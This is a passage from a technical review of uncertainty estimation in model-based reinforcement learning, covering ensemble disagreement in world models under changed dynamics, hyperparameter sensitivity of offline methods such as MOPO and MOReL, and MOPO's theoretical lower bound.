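Disagreement was a useful signal for monitoring when the world was unchanged. Over 200 rollouts, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, comparing only predictions at the same step. Disagreement also tended to rise when the block moved more, and fast movement is harder to predict, but the correlation was still 0.41 after adjusting for the block's movement.

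In open loop, the correlation between disagreement and error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 by step 15. Starting from three real frames instead of one made no difference. Pooling all the steps gave a higher correlation, but the step count alone predicted error equally well. On ANYmal D, disagreement had predicted error better than the step count from eight steps on.

The attractor did not reappear in DINO-WM. Under familiar conditions, DINO-WM's disagreement rose roughly linearly over the 50 steps. It kept growing along with the error but became poor at identifying the worst rollouts. In the RSSM study, average disagreement did not follow the growth of the error. Berger and colleagues reported averages at each step, which do not show whether disagreement could still rank rollouts of the same length, since it could rank them well even while its average fell.

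The difference might come from the training objective. Berger and colleagues suspect that the attractor arises from the way RSSMs learn their latent space, and DINO-WM has neither a KL term nor a random latent state. However, when Khan and Šiljak gave DINO-WM unusual action sequences, physical error at step 10 rose from 38 to 99 pixels while disagreement rose by only a fifth, and by step 50 it was below its level for ordinary actions. Vakalis found that the predictions of five other DINOv2-based models moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the results did not meet the preset criterion for an attractor.

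Predictions can contain information about their own errors even when the ranking is weak. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning*, trained a separate network on rollouts of a frozen DINO-WM, using labels for where each part of the scene really went. For a robot arm lifting a block, the network's 90% regions contained the true location in 89 to 92% of cases from the front camera and 83 to 89% from the side. The network learned how wrong the deterministic world model's predictions usually were. But its output depends only on the prediction and the starting image, so it has no direct way to respond if the physics changes afterwards.

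### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

A robot most needs a warning when its environment stops behaving as it did in training. Khan and Šiljak introduced such changes partway through rollouts and compared each rollout with an otherwise identical one without the change. They used monitoring mode because a change during an open-loop rollout never reaches the ensemble's input, so it cannot affect the predictions or their spread. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout.

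| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block switched from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Shove of 80 pixels, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | no real change | 1.13 |

The ensemble could not have anticipated the shove, but the displaced block was visible in its input frames two steps later, and disagreement was then 0.74 times its normal value. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal rollouts went off in 3% of rollouts with the shove and 2% of those on the slippery floor. The response to lighting was also small, and the alarm was not a useful detector of any of these changes.

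The distance between the predicted features and those of the observed frame did double on the slippery floor. This distance can be measured only after the step, so a planner cannot use it to compare rollouts in advance.

Two checks support the result for the slippery floor. The block moved almost twice as far there, which by itself should have raised disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement fell in every group, to between 0.55 and 0.86 of its normal value. The increase in physical error was 2.79-fold before correcting for the probe's own errors and 3.04-fold after. A separate test with several fixed levels of friction failed the same checks, and they do not count it as evidence.

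### The movement that the predictor does not use

DINO-WM's predictor receives three frames, the action, and the position and velocity of the pusher, but not the speed of the block. It would have to estimate that speed by comparing frames, and a block that keeps sliding after the pusher has stopped is the main evidence of a slippery floor.

Khan and Šiljak therefore edited the frames, in one version replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. This removed all visible motion but left the scene and actions unchanged. On the slippery floor, the block had typically travelled 46 pixels and turned 17 degrees across the three frames, so the edit removed a lot of relevant information. Yet the one-step latent error fell by 2.5% for the model Zhou and colleagues had released, and rose by only 1.7 to 2.8% for the three ensemble members.

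In the other version, the earlier frames came from a different rollout. Latent error rose by 6 to 65%, and disagreement rose by 24 to 28%, compared with 5% when only the motion was missing. The predictor uses its earlier frames but makes almost no use of how the block moved between them.

A small classifier given the same frozen features could tell slippery-floor sequences from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, meaning that it scored the slippery sequence higher in 77% of pairs containing one of each. The encoder was therefore not the main obstacle on the slippery floor, although the classifier may have relied partly on where the block ended up rather than on how it moved. For the change in friction, the AUROC was only 0.60, so the features may lack the information needed to detect it.

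Khan and Šiljak trace this to the training data. A block on the normal floor stops as soon as the pusher loses contact with it, so a single frame and the action are almost enough to predict what comes next. A predictor can therefore reach a low loss without information about the block's earlier movement.

This may also explain why disagreement fell rather than staying flat. In the training data, a block that nothing touches stays where it is. If all three members learned that rule, they would agree that a sliding block is about to stop, and all three would be wrong. A shove that moves the block away from the pusher would have the same effect. Khan and Šiljak do not report a comparison of steps with and without contact, which would show whether this explanation is right.

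### Changed inputs and changed dynamics

Let x be everything the predictor receives and y the next latent state. An *input shift*, which statisticians call covariate shift, changes the input distribution p(x) but not p(y | x). New lighting is an example. A *change in the dynamics*, or concept shift, changes p(y | x), so the same situation and action lead to a different next state. This happens when an object is replaced by a heavier one that looks the same.

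Once an ensemble is trained, its disagreement depends only on the input x. If the dynamics change but x does not, disagreement stays the same, however wrong the predictions become. A change in the dynamics can affect disagreement only if it alters later inputs in ways that affect the members' predictions. For example, a block that slides without being touched is evidence of such a change, but the Push-T predictors did not use it.

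In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a similar failure in a Dreamer model. They trained it on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's score was about the same inside the zone as outside it. In the rollout they describe, the score stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle, although the distance between predicted and observed latent states jumped as soon as the car entered the zone. This ensemble followed the design of Seo and colleagues, so the problem is not limited to frozen image features.

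Other tests by Cao and Bansal fit the distinction only roughly. In one, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ensemble flagged the action as unfamiliar, and a safety filter based on it prevented many of the failures. The filter prevented far fewer when the model received images that were ten steps old, each of which looked normal. In the example they show, the ensemble's score stayed below its threshold although the predictions were wrong. In a simulated task that required putting a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, the score crossed its threshold so often that the robot stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that complex scenes and contacts make ensemble members disagree more often, so an ensemble that misses changes in a simple scene can raise too many alarms in a complicated one.

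Khan and Šiljak think a more diverse ensemble would not help. They argue that if no member uses the block's motion, the members have "nothing to disagree about", whatever their initial weights. This is convincing for networks that differ only in their starting weights and data samples, because all of them can reach a low loss by the same shortcut.

It is less convincing for members that learn different rules. Suppose one member predicts that an untouched block stays still, and another predicts that a block keeps its present speed. In training, an untouched block has no speed, so both rules predict no movement and fit the data. On a slippery floor, where the block slides ten pixels per step, their predictions differ by ten pixels. It is difficult to get some members to learn the second rule, which requires changing their inputs, architecture or training data rather than their seeds. Khan and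 Šiljak propose testing different encoders and other sources of diversity but have not yet done so.

The Push-T ensemble had only three members, each trained with about 5% of the released model's optimisation steps, and their errors on held-out data were more than twice the released model's. The frame-editing result does not depend on these weaknesses, because the released model showed it too. But that model is a single network, so it has no disagreement to measure. Fully trained members would probably disagree by different amounts, which could change the alarm rates. The study also covers only one task and one set of seeds, in a deterministic simulator.

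### Near and far from the training policy

Vakalis tested disagreement among five predictors of a simulated cheetah's movement, which shared frozen DINOv2 features but had separate random starts. When the actions came from the kind of policy that had produced the training data, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080).

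To find out what caused the drop, Vakalis separately varied how unusual the starting situation was and how unusual the following actions were. The correlation weakened as either became more unusual. Each of the two headline figures was calculated within one group of situations, so they do not show whether disagreement was higher overall under random actions. An alarm based on disagreement might still separate familiar from unfamiliar behaviour, even if it could not rank the unfamiliar cases by error.

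One correction is to measure how far a situation lies from the training data and add that to the disagreement. Vakalis weighted the two equally. On the five DINOv2-based predictors, the combined score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, by 0.024.

Vakalis then held the formula fixed and tested it on models that had not been used to choose it. One test used three runs of TD-MPC2, a world model that learns its latent space partly from rewards. Another used three runs of LeWorldModel on new situations. Vakalis treats these as two directions of transfer, although the second is not an exact reversal of the first. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the model's error.

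| Model | Disagreement alone | Combined score | Distance from data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

In both tests, the correction worsened the ranking by about as much as it had improved the ranking on the original models. These differences are too small to matter much in practice, but the reversal means an engineer cannot assume the correction will help a new model. Plain disagreement remained informative in both tests. However, the tests mixed situations at different distances from the training data, so some of its success may come from separating near situations from far ones rather than from ranking errors at a given distance.

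The correlation for disagreement alone was much lower for LeWorldModel than for TD-MPC2, though the two tests used different situations. The three individual LeWorldModel runs had correlations between 0.47 and 0.51, so the random seed made little difference here. All of these figures come from the cheetah and cover predictions only five steps ahead.

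## How much do results depend on the settings?

Every measurement so far came from a model with a particular ensemble size, training time and rollout length. Changing any of these settings may affect the uncertainty estimate, the policy trained with it, or both.

An offline method that penalises uncertainty has at least six settings. The engineer must choose the penalty's formula, its weight λ, the number of models and the rollout horizon, as well as how strongly to regularise the networks (for instance with weight decay) and when to stop training them.

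Tuning these settings one at a time is risky because several of them change the same quantity, the product λu that is subtracted from the reward. For example, MOReL's penalty is the largest gap between any two members' predictions. If those predictions are Gaussian, going from 4 members to 15 raises the average size of this gap in one coordinate by 69%, which has much the same effect on the policy as raising λ by 69%. Weight decay can shrink the disagreement where data are missing, which acts like lowering λ only there.

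Rewards and penalties both add up over a rollout, so a longer horizon does not by itself call for a different penalty weight λ. But it gives the policy more chances to reach a state where the model is wrong, and a weak penalty may then fail. Short rollouts have a drawback too. Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025), in *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, point out that they stay close to states earlier policies visited, while longer ones reach the states the current policy would visit.

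### The number of models

The spread of a small ensemble is a noisy estimate of the spread of a very large one. For Gaussian predictions, a variance estimated from N members has a relative standard error of √(2/(N − 1)). For one coordinate with a true variance of 1, the table gives this error, the range that contains 90% of the estimates, and the average largest gap between two members.

| Members | Standard error of the variance | 90% of estimates lie between | Average largest gap |
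|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.18 and 2.37 | 2.33 |
| 7 | 58% | 0.27 and 2.10 | 2.70 |
| 15 | 38% | 0.47 and 1.69 | 3.47 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.78 and 1.24 | 5.02 |

Halving the standard error of a five-member ensemble requires increasing it from five members to 17. More rollouts do not help, because the members are fixed after training and their disagreement at a given state is the same each time the policy returns to it.

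Training a policy to maximise penalised reward can exploit this noise, because it tends to favour places where the ensemble members agree by chance. With five members, the estimated variance in one coordinate is less than a tenth of the true variance in 1.8% of cases, compared with 0.04% with ten members. The risk is smaller when the penalty averages over many coordinates whose disagreements are independent.

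A larger ensemble makes the variance less noisy, but it also increases any penalty based on a maximum. Going from 5 members to 15 raises the average largest gap between members in one coordinate by 49%. It raises the standard deviation of the means by only about 8%, because dividing by N instead of N − 1 underestimates the variance slightly less in a larger ensemble. The maximum grows more slowly when a distance covers many independent coordinates, since all pairs of members are then about equally far apart. Going from 5 members to 100 increases the largest distance by roughly a fifth with 45 coordinates, but more than doubles the largest gap in one coordinate.

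Lu and colleagues saw this pattern in trained models. As they added members, the distributions of MOPO's and MOReL's penalties shifted, while the total ensemble standard deviation changed least. They found no number of members that was best in every setting. Larger ensembles tracked the true error better in some settings and worse in others, depending on the robot, the data and the formula. This is plausible because extra members reduce sampling noise but do not help detect an error that all the members share.

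The usual ensemble size comes from convention. MBPO, an online method from 2019, trains seven models and generates rollouts with the five that predict best on held-out data. Lu and colleagues could find no stated reason for this choice. MOPO also generates rollouts with five models but computes the penalty from all seven. MOReL uses four models for both.

### Six penalties and the true error

Most of the evidence on how these settings affect offline learning comes from Lu and colleagues, who used D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. Each robot has several datasets, named after the policy that collected them. "Random" comes from an untrained policy and "medium" from a partly trained one. "Mixed" holds everything an agent recorded while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" combines medium and expert data.

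The correlations given earlier for the ensemble standard deviation come from two tests in this study. The transfer test uses recordings from other policies, and the exploitation test uses rollouts from policies that exploit the model. The exploitation test loads each imagined state and action into the simulator and compares the true next state with the predicted one. This measures only the error that a single step adds, which, on Singh's reading of MOPO, is what a penalty has to cover. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each penalty with the squared error, averaged over datasets and 12 seeds.

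| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Total ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest pairwise gap (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest member variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance (LOMPO) | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
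| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The two penalties built on likelihoods did badly almost everywhere. Lu and colleagues suggest that likelihoods are too sensitive to small faults in the predicted Gaussians. They add that LOMPO's formula was designed for a latent model with smoother dynamics, and the KL formula was designed for online learning with much less data.

The other four penalties never differ by more than 0.08 within a column. On HalfCheetah, moving from recorded data to exploiting policies lowered each of their scores by 0.20 to 0.22, so the policy's behaviour mattered more there than the choice among these four formulas. Hopper showed no such drop, so we can't assume that another robot would show a drop of the same size.

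Lu and colleagues also found that the median error rose with the number of steps in a rollout, but individual rollouts had sudden spikes in error, after which the model often returned to accurate predictions. The ensemble standard deviation detected the largest 10% of errors with an AUROC of 0.90. It was worse at detecting the states farthest from the training data (0.79), and some distant states had small errors.

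Spikes help explain why a long rollout can be useful. If each step has a 1% chance of a spike, 5% of five-step rollouts and 35% of 43-step rollouts contain one, but in both cases only 1% of the steps in the policy's training data are bad. If the penalty catches those steps, the policy can still learn from the rest. In practice, the share of bad steps will be higher in long rollouts because the median error rises.

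### What tuning gained

Lu and colleagues then searched for the best settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next settings. They varied the penalty formula, λ, the horizon (1 to 50 steps) and the number of models (1 to 15), and ran a separate search for each dataset. Their baseline was MOPO, run in the same code, with λ and the horizon each set to 1 or 5. On the D4RL scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

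| Dataset | Models | λ | Horizon | Penalty | MOPO score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 10 | 6.64 | 12 | Standard deviation | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 11 | 0.96 | 37 | Variance | 52.8 | 58.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 12 | 5.92 | 6 | Variance | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 7 | 4.56 | 5 | MOPO's | 67.6 | 104.2 |
| Hopper random | 6 | 4.46 | 47 | Standard deviation | 4.2 | 12.1 |
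| Hopper mixed | 7 | 5.90 | 5 | MOPO's | 66.7 | 90.8 |
| Hopper medium | 7 | 37.28 | 42 | Standard deviation | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 12 | 39.08 | 43 | MOPO's | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| Walker2d random | 10 | 0.21 | 12 | Variance | 13.6 | 21.7 |
| Walker2d mixed | 13 | 2.48 | 47 | Standard deviation | 37.6 | 65.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 8 | 5.28 | 14 | Standard deviation | −0.1 | 79.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 12 | 0.99 | 37 | Standard deviation | 46.2 | 97.1 |
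| Average | | | | | 34.2 | 65.2 |

Tuning nearly doubled the average score, and the gain was statistically significant on nine of the twelve datasets. The average gain was 10 points on HalfCheetah but more than 41 on both Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d.

Weights for different formulas are not comparable, but on four datasets in the table the search chose the same formula, the standard deviation, with a horizon of at least 37 steps. The weights on those datasets were 0.99, 2.48, 4.46 and 37.28, a 38-fold range. The weights for the two Hopper datasets differ eightfold, despite nearly the same number of models and horizon.

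These values are less exact than they look. The search tried each combination with only one seed, so luck affected which one won. A winning value does not show how much worse nearby values would have been. The stated range for λ was 1 to 100, but three of the winning values are below 1. The search also changed four settings at once, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the 31-point gain.

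In a further test on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand, the tuned scores were higher than MOPO's on all six datasets. On expert recordings of turning a pen, for example, the tuned score was 50.6, compared with MOPO's 15.1. But the six settings listed for Adroit exactly match six of the locomotion settings. Either the table contains a copying error or there was no separate search for Adroit, so these settings are not independent evidence for long horizons.

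### One setting for every robot

The best evidence on how much tuning is necessary comes from a simpler test in the same study. Lu and colleagues used ten models, the ensemble standard deviation and a horizon of 20 steps on all twelve datasets. They adjusted λ during training with a rule that compared the average penalty with a fixed target of 1. Once λ settles, the average penalty should be close to the target whatever the units of the uncertainty, so doubling every uncertainty would halve λ and leave the policy unchanged.

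This single configuration scored 49.0 on average, so it achieved about half of the gain from full tuning without a search on each dataset. Taking the better of two configurations for each dataset raised the average to 57.8. The second configuration used a horizon of 10 steps and a target of 0.5.

Lu and colleagues chose the single configuration after studying HalfCheetah and Hopper, so it depended on earlier access to the simulator. Walker2d was a partial check because they had left it out of that analysis. An engineer with an unfamiliar robot might get less than half of the gain.

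Such a search misses some settings because the published descriptions omit them or differ from the code. According to Lu and colleagues, MOPO's code applies a different strength of weight decay to each layer. It also trains on the likelihood loss but selects models by squared error. MOReL's code calculates its threshold differently from the paper and includes a minimum rollout length of four steps that the paper does not mention. Lu and colleagues kept MOPO's weight decay fixed, so their experiments don't show how much the results depend on it.

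### A sensitive estimate or a sensitive policy

If a setting multiplies every uncertainty by the same factor, dividing the penalty weight λ by that factor keeps the policy the same. But two estimates that rank states almost identically can produce very different policies.

On Hopper, the ensemble variance and standard deviation correlated almost equally with the error in the exploitation test (0.77 and 0.79). Yet Lu and colleagues report that the variance never led to high scores on Hopper, while it improved scores on HalfCheetah. The two formulas differ mainly in how they spread the penalty across states, since a state with three times the standard deviation has nine times the variance.

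The formula with the highest correlation didn't always perform best, either. On Hopper, MOPO's penalty had the weakest correlation of the four good formulas in both tests, but the search chose it for two of the four datasets. Its values are bunched together, with few extreme penalties, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the shape of this distribution may matter as much as calibration.

Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. On Hopper's mixed data, the default MOPO scored 66.7 with a standard deviation of 27.8 over four seeds. When results vary this much, it matters when training stops. Lu and colleagues averaged the last ten rounds of policy training instead of picking the best one, and note that earlier papers often don't make their procedure clear.

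Lutter and colleagues measured how ensemble size affects planning, using a planner that averaged the predicted reward over the ensemble and applied no uncertainty penalty. For networks without a variance output, an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball-in-a-cup task and added up to 20% on the others. Networks with a variance output benefited more, but for both types the gain beyond five members was marginal. Extra members can therefore stop improving planning while the variance estimate is still very noisy.

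They also varied the amount of noise added to the network's inputs during training, a form of regularisation. Networks with a variance output could not solve the ball-in-a-cup task without this noise, but too much of it sharply reduced the reward. Training rollouts also worked best at an intermediate length, three to five steps, although the prediction error kept falling with longer ones.

After a random search for good settings on each robot, several designs earned comparable rewards on every robot except the humanoid, for which no design produced a usable model. This suggests that tuning can help choose among working models but cannot always produce one.

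### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Tuning is easier in online learning because the agent keeps collecting real returns. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), cited by Lu and colleagues, tuned settings automatically during online training in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used population-based training, which runs many agents at once and repeatedly replaces the weaker agents' settings with variations on the stronger agents' settings. The improvement was so large that the tuned agent broke the physics simulator. This result needs a caveat, because a search guided by return will exploit faults in a simulator as readily as faults in a learned model.

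Some recent online methods work with the same settings across tasks. Kubo and colleagues use two separate rollout lengths where most methods use one. They run 20-step rollouts to generate states that the current policy would visit, then run a five-step rollout from each state to compute the gradients that improve the policy. Longer gradient rollouts would make the gradients too noisy. With one configuration for every task, their method matched the data efficiency of a leading alternative on a standard benchmark in a sixteenth of the running time.

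Offline methods still commonly tune their settings separately for each dataset. In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose ROMI, which replaces the uncertainty penalty with a pessimistic model. ROMI trains the model to predict next states whose value is close to the worst value within a distance ξ of the recorded next state. They tried ξ at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and rollouts of two and five steps, then kept the settings that performed best on each dataset. The chosen ξ ranged from 0.01 to 1 across the twelve D4RL datasets, so the degree of caution still has to be chosen even without an uncertainty estimate. NEUBAY, another recent offline method, also tunes two settings per dataset.

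The same study shows that a flat sensitivity curve can be misleading. RAMBO, the 2022 method that ROMI builds on, trains its model to lower the policy's estimated value and gives this goal a weight of 0.0003. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, Qiao and colleagues saw no clear difference in the estimated values between weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 the values diverged towards minus infinity, and at 0.1 the gradients exploded as well. The pessimism had almost no effect at the first three weights, so testing only those would have made the method look robust.

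*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports scores that change little with the settings of its method, HiP3. HiP3 trains a pool of policies from recorded data, some of which seek predicted reward while others avoid uncertainty, so it doesn't have to commit to one λ. It then fine-tunes them over 100,000 real steps, choosing a policy at each step according to the current state. Across the tested values of four settings specific to HiP3, the average score on four tasks stayed between 79.4 and 82.1.

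Those four settings do not include the ones that caused trouble elsewhere. The offline rollout length still differs by robot: one step for Walker2d, three for HalfCheetah and five for Hopper. The training time of the dynamics model matters far more than any of the four. Cutting the limit on training epochs per model update from the default of five to one lowered the average score from 82.1 to 39.2, and the score on Hopper's mixed data from 100.1 to 26.1. Raising the limit to ten had little effect on the average, which was 80.6.

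HiP3's experiments also show that the best degree of pessimism depends on where the policy will be used. For each of four datasets, its developers picked one optimistic and one pessimistic policy in advance and fine-tuned them separately. On the original task, the pessimistic policies averaged 86.2 and the optimistic ones 57.2. On a changed task, with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and a different reward, the pessimistic policies averaged 33.8 and the optimistic ones 68.2. The uncertainty estimate was the same in both cases, and even with a perfectly calibrated one, an engineer could not have known which policy to prefer before knowing the task.

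Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, avoid step-by-step rollouts by training a model that takes a number n as input and directly predicts the state n steps ahead. The model learns from its own intermediate predictions during training but doesn't need them when the agent uses it. The horizon is still a setting, because the method draws n at random and caps it to keep training stable. It also raises the typical n gradually, since distant predictions are inaccurate early in training.

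### Choosing without trials

In a real offline problem, nobody can run each candidate policy to find the best setting, but benchmark studies usually do this in a simulator. The search by Lu and colleagues took about 200 hours on one graphics card for each dataset, and they describe a single fixed setting as the most realistic test for real applications. A user could expect a score closer to 49.0 than to their 65.2, which depends on knowing the right settings.

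Choosing settings by true return also inflates the reported scores. Suppose two settings are equally good and scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. Running each setting once and reporting the better score adds 5.6 points on average. Using fresh seeds for the final evaluation would remove this bias.

The learned model's predicted return cannot replace the true return when choosing λ. Because u is never negative, raising λ can only lower a policy's predicted penalised return, Σ(r − λu), or leave it unchanged. The same holds for the highest penalised return that any policy can reach, so an engineer who picked the run with the highest value would tend to choose λ = 0. Comparing the runs by their predicted returns without the penalty leads to the same choice, because the run with λ = 0 maximises that quantity. Both rules favour the policy with the most freedom to exploit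 the model.

Prediction error on held-out recordings is another candidate, but it cannot be used to choose λ, because λ does not affect how the model trains in MOPO. It is also a poor way to choose the model's own settings. Lutter and colleagues found that it did not predict which of two trained models would plan better. On the ball-in-a-cup task, only a coarse time step led to a high reward, although its prediction error was ten times that of finer steps.

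A more promising option is to estimate each policy's return from the recordings. *Fitted Q evaluation* learns a function Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy π. It repeatedly fits Q to the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where r and s′ are the recorded reward and next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The method needs no dynamics model, so it does not inherit that model's errors. It does need recordings that cover what the policy would do, and its networks have settings of their own.

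*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* used fitted Q evaluation to choose which policies in HiP3's pool to fine-tune. HiP3 usually chooses by running every policy once on the new task for up to 500 steps. With a pool of 100 policies, these trials could take 50,000 real steps, which are not counted in the 100,000-step fine-tuning budget. Replacing them with fitted Q evaluation lowered the final average score from 82.1 to 78.4. The score fell most on Hopper's random data, from 95.2 to 87.1, and did not fall on Hopper's mixed data.

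A loss of 3.7 points is small, but this was an easy test for offline selection. HiP3 kept the five highest-ranked policies, so the best one did not have to rank first, and fine-tuning could then improve a poor choice. The test also compared policies that had already been trained, with the horizon and the model's training time fixed. Purely offline learning requires a single choice that cannot be corrected later. Lu and colleagues call for research on better offline evaluation and cite 2020 work by Paine and colleagues, which found that offline methods without a dynamics model are also sensitive to their settings.

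## What does a wrong estimate do to planning and policy learning?

Model exploitation starts when a model is searched for the best of many options, because the search tends to choose one whose return the model overestimates. A penalty for uncertainty should prevent this if the uncertainty estimate is large enough wherever the model is wrong. Experiments confirm that agents trained on a fixed dataset need some protection of this kind, but there is much weaker experimental evidence that the penalty has to be a calibrated estimate of the model's error.

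### Choosing the most overestimated plan

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true return of exactly 100, using a model whose predictions have independent Gaussian errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return, which is about 132 on average, so the chosen plan's true return is on average about 32 lower than predicted. Each prediction is unbiased on its own, but taking the maximum introduces a bias that grows with the number of plans, from about 22 with 50 plans to about 32 with 1,000.

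Prediction errors don't hurt a planner when every plan is equally good, but they do when the worse plans also have the larger errors. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 stay close to the training data and have a true return of 100, with a prediction error whose standard deviation is 2. The other 100 lead into unfamiliar states and have a true return of 60, with an error whose standard deviation is 30. The highest predicted return is then about 106 among the familiar plans and about 135 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner picks an unfamiliar plan more than 99% of the time and gets a true return of 60 instead of 100.

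Policy learning is a longer search of the same kind, with many thousands of updates that each move the policy towards actions with higher predicted value. In Lutter and colleagues' experiment, such a search produced a humanoid that floated in mid-air. It may also have produced the excess reward that Berger and colleagues measured in Dreamer-style rollouts.

### The lower bound behind MOPO

MOPO, the offline method that subtracts λu from the predicted reward, has a theory of how large u must be to prevent this. Let η(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the real environment, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and let η̂(π) be its expected return in the model. Let V(s) be the real return that π can expect from state s onwards. Yu and colleagues start from the difference that one wrong prediction makes to the future:

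G(s, a) = E[V(ŝ′)] − E[V(s′)]

Here ŝ′ is the next state according to the model and s′ is the true one. The gap between the two returns is then exactly

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ E[ Σₜ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the states sₜ come from rollouts in the model. To prove this, let the policy run in the model for j steps and in the real environment from then on. With j = 0 the expected return is η, and as j grows it approaches η̂. Raising j by one replaces a single real transition with a predicted one, which changes the expected return by γʲ⁺¹ E[G]. Adding up all these changes gives the formula. It contains only one-step errors, at states the policy visits in the model, which is why Singh reads the theory as requiring an estimate of one-step error.

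The agent can't compute G, because it doesn't know V. It can bound G by assuming that V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. If the model and the environment are both deterministic, G is then at most L times the distance between ŝ′ and s′. Now suppose that u(s, a) is at least as large as that distance for every state and every action. Setting λ = γL gives

η(π) ≥ E[ Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λu(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

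The right-hand side is the penalised return in the model, which the agent can compute. The policy's return in the real environment is at least this large. With γ = 0.99, the weights γᵗ add up to 100. If L = 2 and u = 0.1 at every step, the total penalty is 0.99 × 2 × 0.1 × 100 = 19.8, so a policy with a return of 200 in the model has a return of at least 180.2 in the real environment.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy MOPO finds, π̂, satisfies

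η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π)

for any other policy π, where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts. The factor of two arises because the model may underrate π by up to λε(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The guarantee is strong for policies that stay where u is small, such as the one that collected the data.

Nobody can check the assumption about L in an offline problem, so Yu and colleagues prefer a milder one, that no reward exceeds r_max. Then λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ), and u must bound the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. This distance is 1, its maximum, whenever the environment is deterministic and the model predicts a Gaussian, however accurate the Gaussian is. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the penalty would be 99 at every step against a reward of at most 1, so the bound would be true but useless. Yu and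 colleagues instead chose their weights for the D4RL benchmark, between 0.5 and 5, by trial.

### Too small a penalty, and too large

If the policy were fixed, the penalty would only need to cover the model's error on average over the states that policy visits. The theory requires the penalty to cover the error at every state and action because the policy can change during training. Training favors policies that reach states and actions where the uncertainty estimate u is too small, so an estimate that is right on average can be wrong almost everywhere the final policy visits.

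In the example of the 1,000 plans, the size of the uncertainty estimates can greatly affect which plan the planner picks, even when the estimates are ranked perfectly. If the planner subtracts twice the correct standard deviation of the error from each prediction, the best familiar plan scores about 102 and the best unfamiliar one about 75, and the planner picks an unfamiliar plan only 3% of the time. If every estimate is a third of the correct value, the ranking is the same, but the scores are 105 and 115, and the planner picks an unfamiliar plan 78% of the time.

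Tripling λ would fix this example, but not a case where the estimate is right in one part of the state space and six times too small in another. To keep the bound in that case, λ would have to be six times larger everywhere. For a policy in the well-estimated part, the loss the bound allows, 2λε, would then rise from 39.6 in the earlier example to 238, which is more than the policy's total return.

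In experiments, removing the penalty did the most harm when the task forced the policy away from the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to favour jumping. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards. Without the penalty, the average return over six seeds was −981 with a standard deviation of 5,625, so some runs failed badly. In a similar task, a four-legged "ant" had to run at 30 degrees to its usual direction, and removing the penalty lowered the return from 2,531 to 19. On HalfCheetah's mixed data with the original rewards, removing the penalty left the average return at about 6,400 but raised the standard deviation from 35 to 429.

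An excessive penalty causes a failure that is easier to overlook, because the agent still does something reasonable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The data cover only machine A, which pays out half the time. The members of an ensemble trained on these data disagree roughly ten times as much about machine B as about A. With a large enough λ, the policy always plays A, even if B would pay every time. An agent without a penalty that can remember results tries B briefly and keeps playing it if it pays better. It loses a little when B is worse.

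### Halting, short rollouts and a latent penalty

MOPO was one of several early attempts to stop a policy exploiting its model, and they use uncertainty in quite different ways.

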